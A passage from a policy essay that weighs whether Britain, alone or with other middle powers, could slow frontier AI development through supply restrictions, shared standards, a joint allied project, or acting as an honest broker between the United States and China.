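Britain's signature might be worth more if the countries that AI policy researchers call "middle powers" signed too. These countries have advanced economies or regional influence but do not produce frontier models. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland all have DeepMind offices. A joint ban by these countries would leave Google's non-American researchers with fewer places to go, though they could still move to California.

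A wider group of countries could do much more. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If these countries restricted supplies together, they could slow the growth of computing power in the United States as well as China. But their companies would lose their best customers, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. They seem very unlikely to take that risk at Britain's request. Britain itself would add little to a threat to restrict supplies until foreign developers depended on chips from companies like Fractile.

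Schwab and colleagues suggest a more modest role. They think middle powers cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but can build what such treaties would need, including common definitions, tests and systems for reporting incidents. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and none of those outside the European Union requires a developer to have its model evaluated. Countries could fill many of these gaps now, before anyone agrees which capabilities to prohibit.

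The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers have much leverage. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's AI Act has been repeatedly delayed and is politically difficult to enforce against frontier developers, and no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control of AI development as a strategic necessity. He argues that countries without a developer will grow weaker because they will suffer AI's disruption while earning few of the profits, and he advises them to concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

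Leicht is persuasive about the present American government, but that government could change its position. If it did, it would quickly need definitions and inspection methods, which middle powers could have ready. Chatham House researchers expect serious co-operation to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. That is a reason to do the preparatory work now, though it gives no reason to expect that work alone to slow AI.

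Belfield's most ambitious proposal would give allies a share in frontier development. The United States and its allies would set up a joint public-private project, starting with a pilot, expanding it if it worked and eventually merging the remaining frontier projects into it. Training would happen at a few heavily guarded sites. Later, the partners could negotiate limits with their adversaries. A single project would be easier to slow down than several competing companies, because its governing board could postpone the next training run.

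Britain would gain more from this than from almost any other arrangement. It could contribute researchers and testers in return for some formal say over training and release, which it has never had over Gemini. Persuading the Americans to share would be difficult. When Belfield wrote in 2024, the American government required developers to report large training runs and was building a network of institutes with its allies. But in June 2026 it reportedly thought that exempting even a G7 ally from an export ban would be illogical. Burnham's new AI defence partnership with Washington, which he announced at the United Nations, is intended to protect critical infrastructure and falls far short of joint training.

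### Little to give up

In arms-control negotiations, states mostly trade restraint for restraint. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were the three original parties to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Harold Macmillan, then prime minister, had pressed hard for a ban, but Britain also had bombs of its own to stop testing. Britain has no frontier AI training run of its own to stop, so if it offered not to build a rival to Gemini, the other parties would be making concessions to prevent something that was unlikely to happen anyway.

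Burnham in effect argues that having less at stake makes Britain more believable. The United States and China each suspect that the other would use an agreement to catch up or stay ahead. Britain has no company that would take the lead if both slowed down, so it can propose a limit without obviously favouring itself. Unlike many neutral countries, it also has people who can tell whether a proposed limit makes technical sense.

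The case for Britain as an honest broker is reasonable, but its neutrality is open to doubt. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, wants American data centres and relies on American models, so Chinese officials may well regard a British draft as an American one. The same closeness could be an advantage in Washington, which at present needs more persuading than Beijing. Britain got the Americans to withdraw their request about AISI's testing in October, although slowing the whole industry would be a much bigger favour.

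Two powers that want a deal don't necessarily need a broker. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on their long-range missiles in 1969 without Britain. A broker is most useful before talks begin, when each side would accept a limit but fears looking weak if it suggests one. Britain could then circulate a draft so that neither side had to propose one, and include inspection methods that AISI had already tried out.
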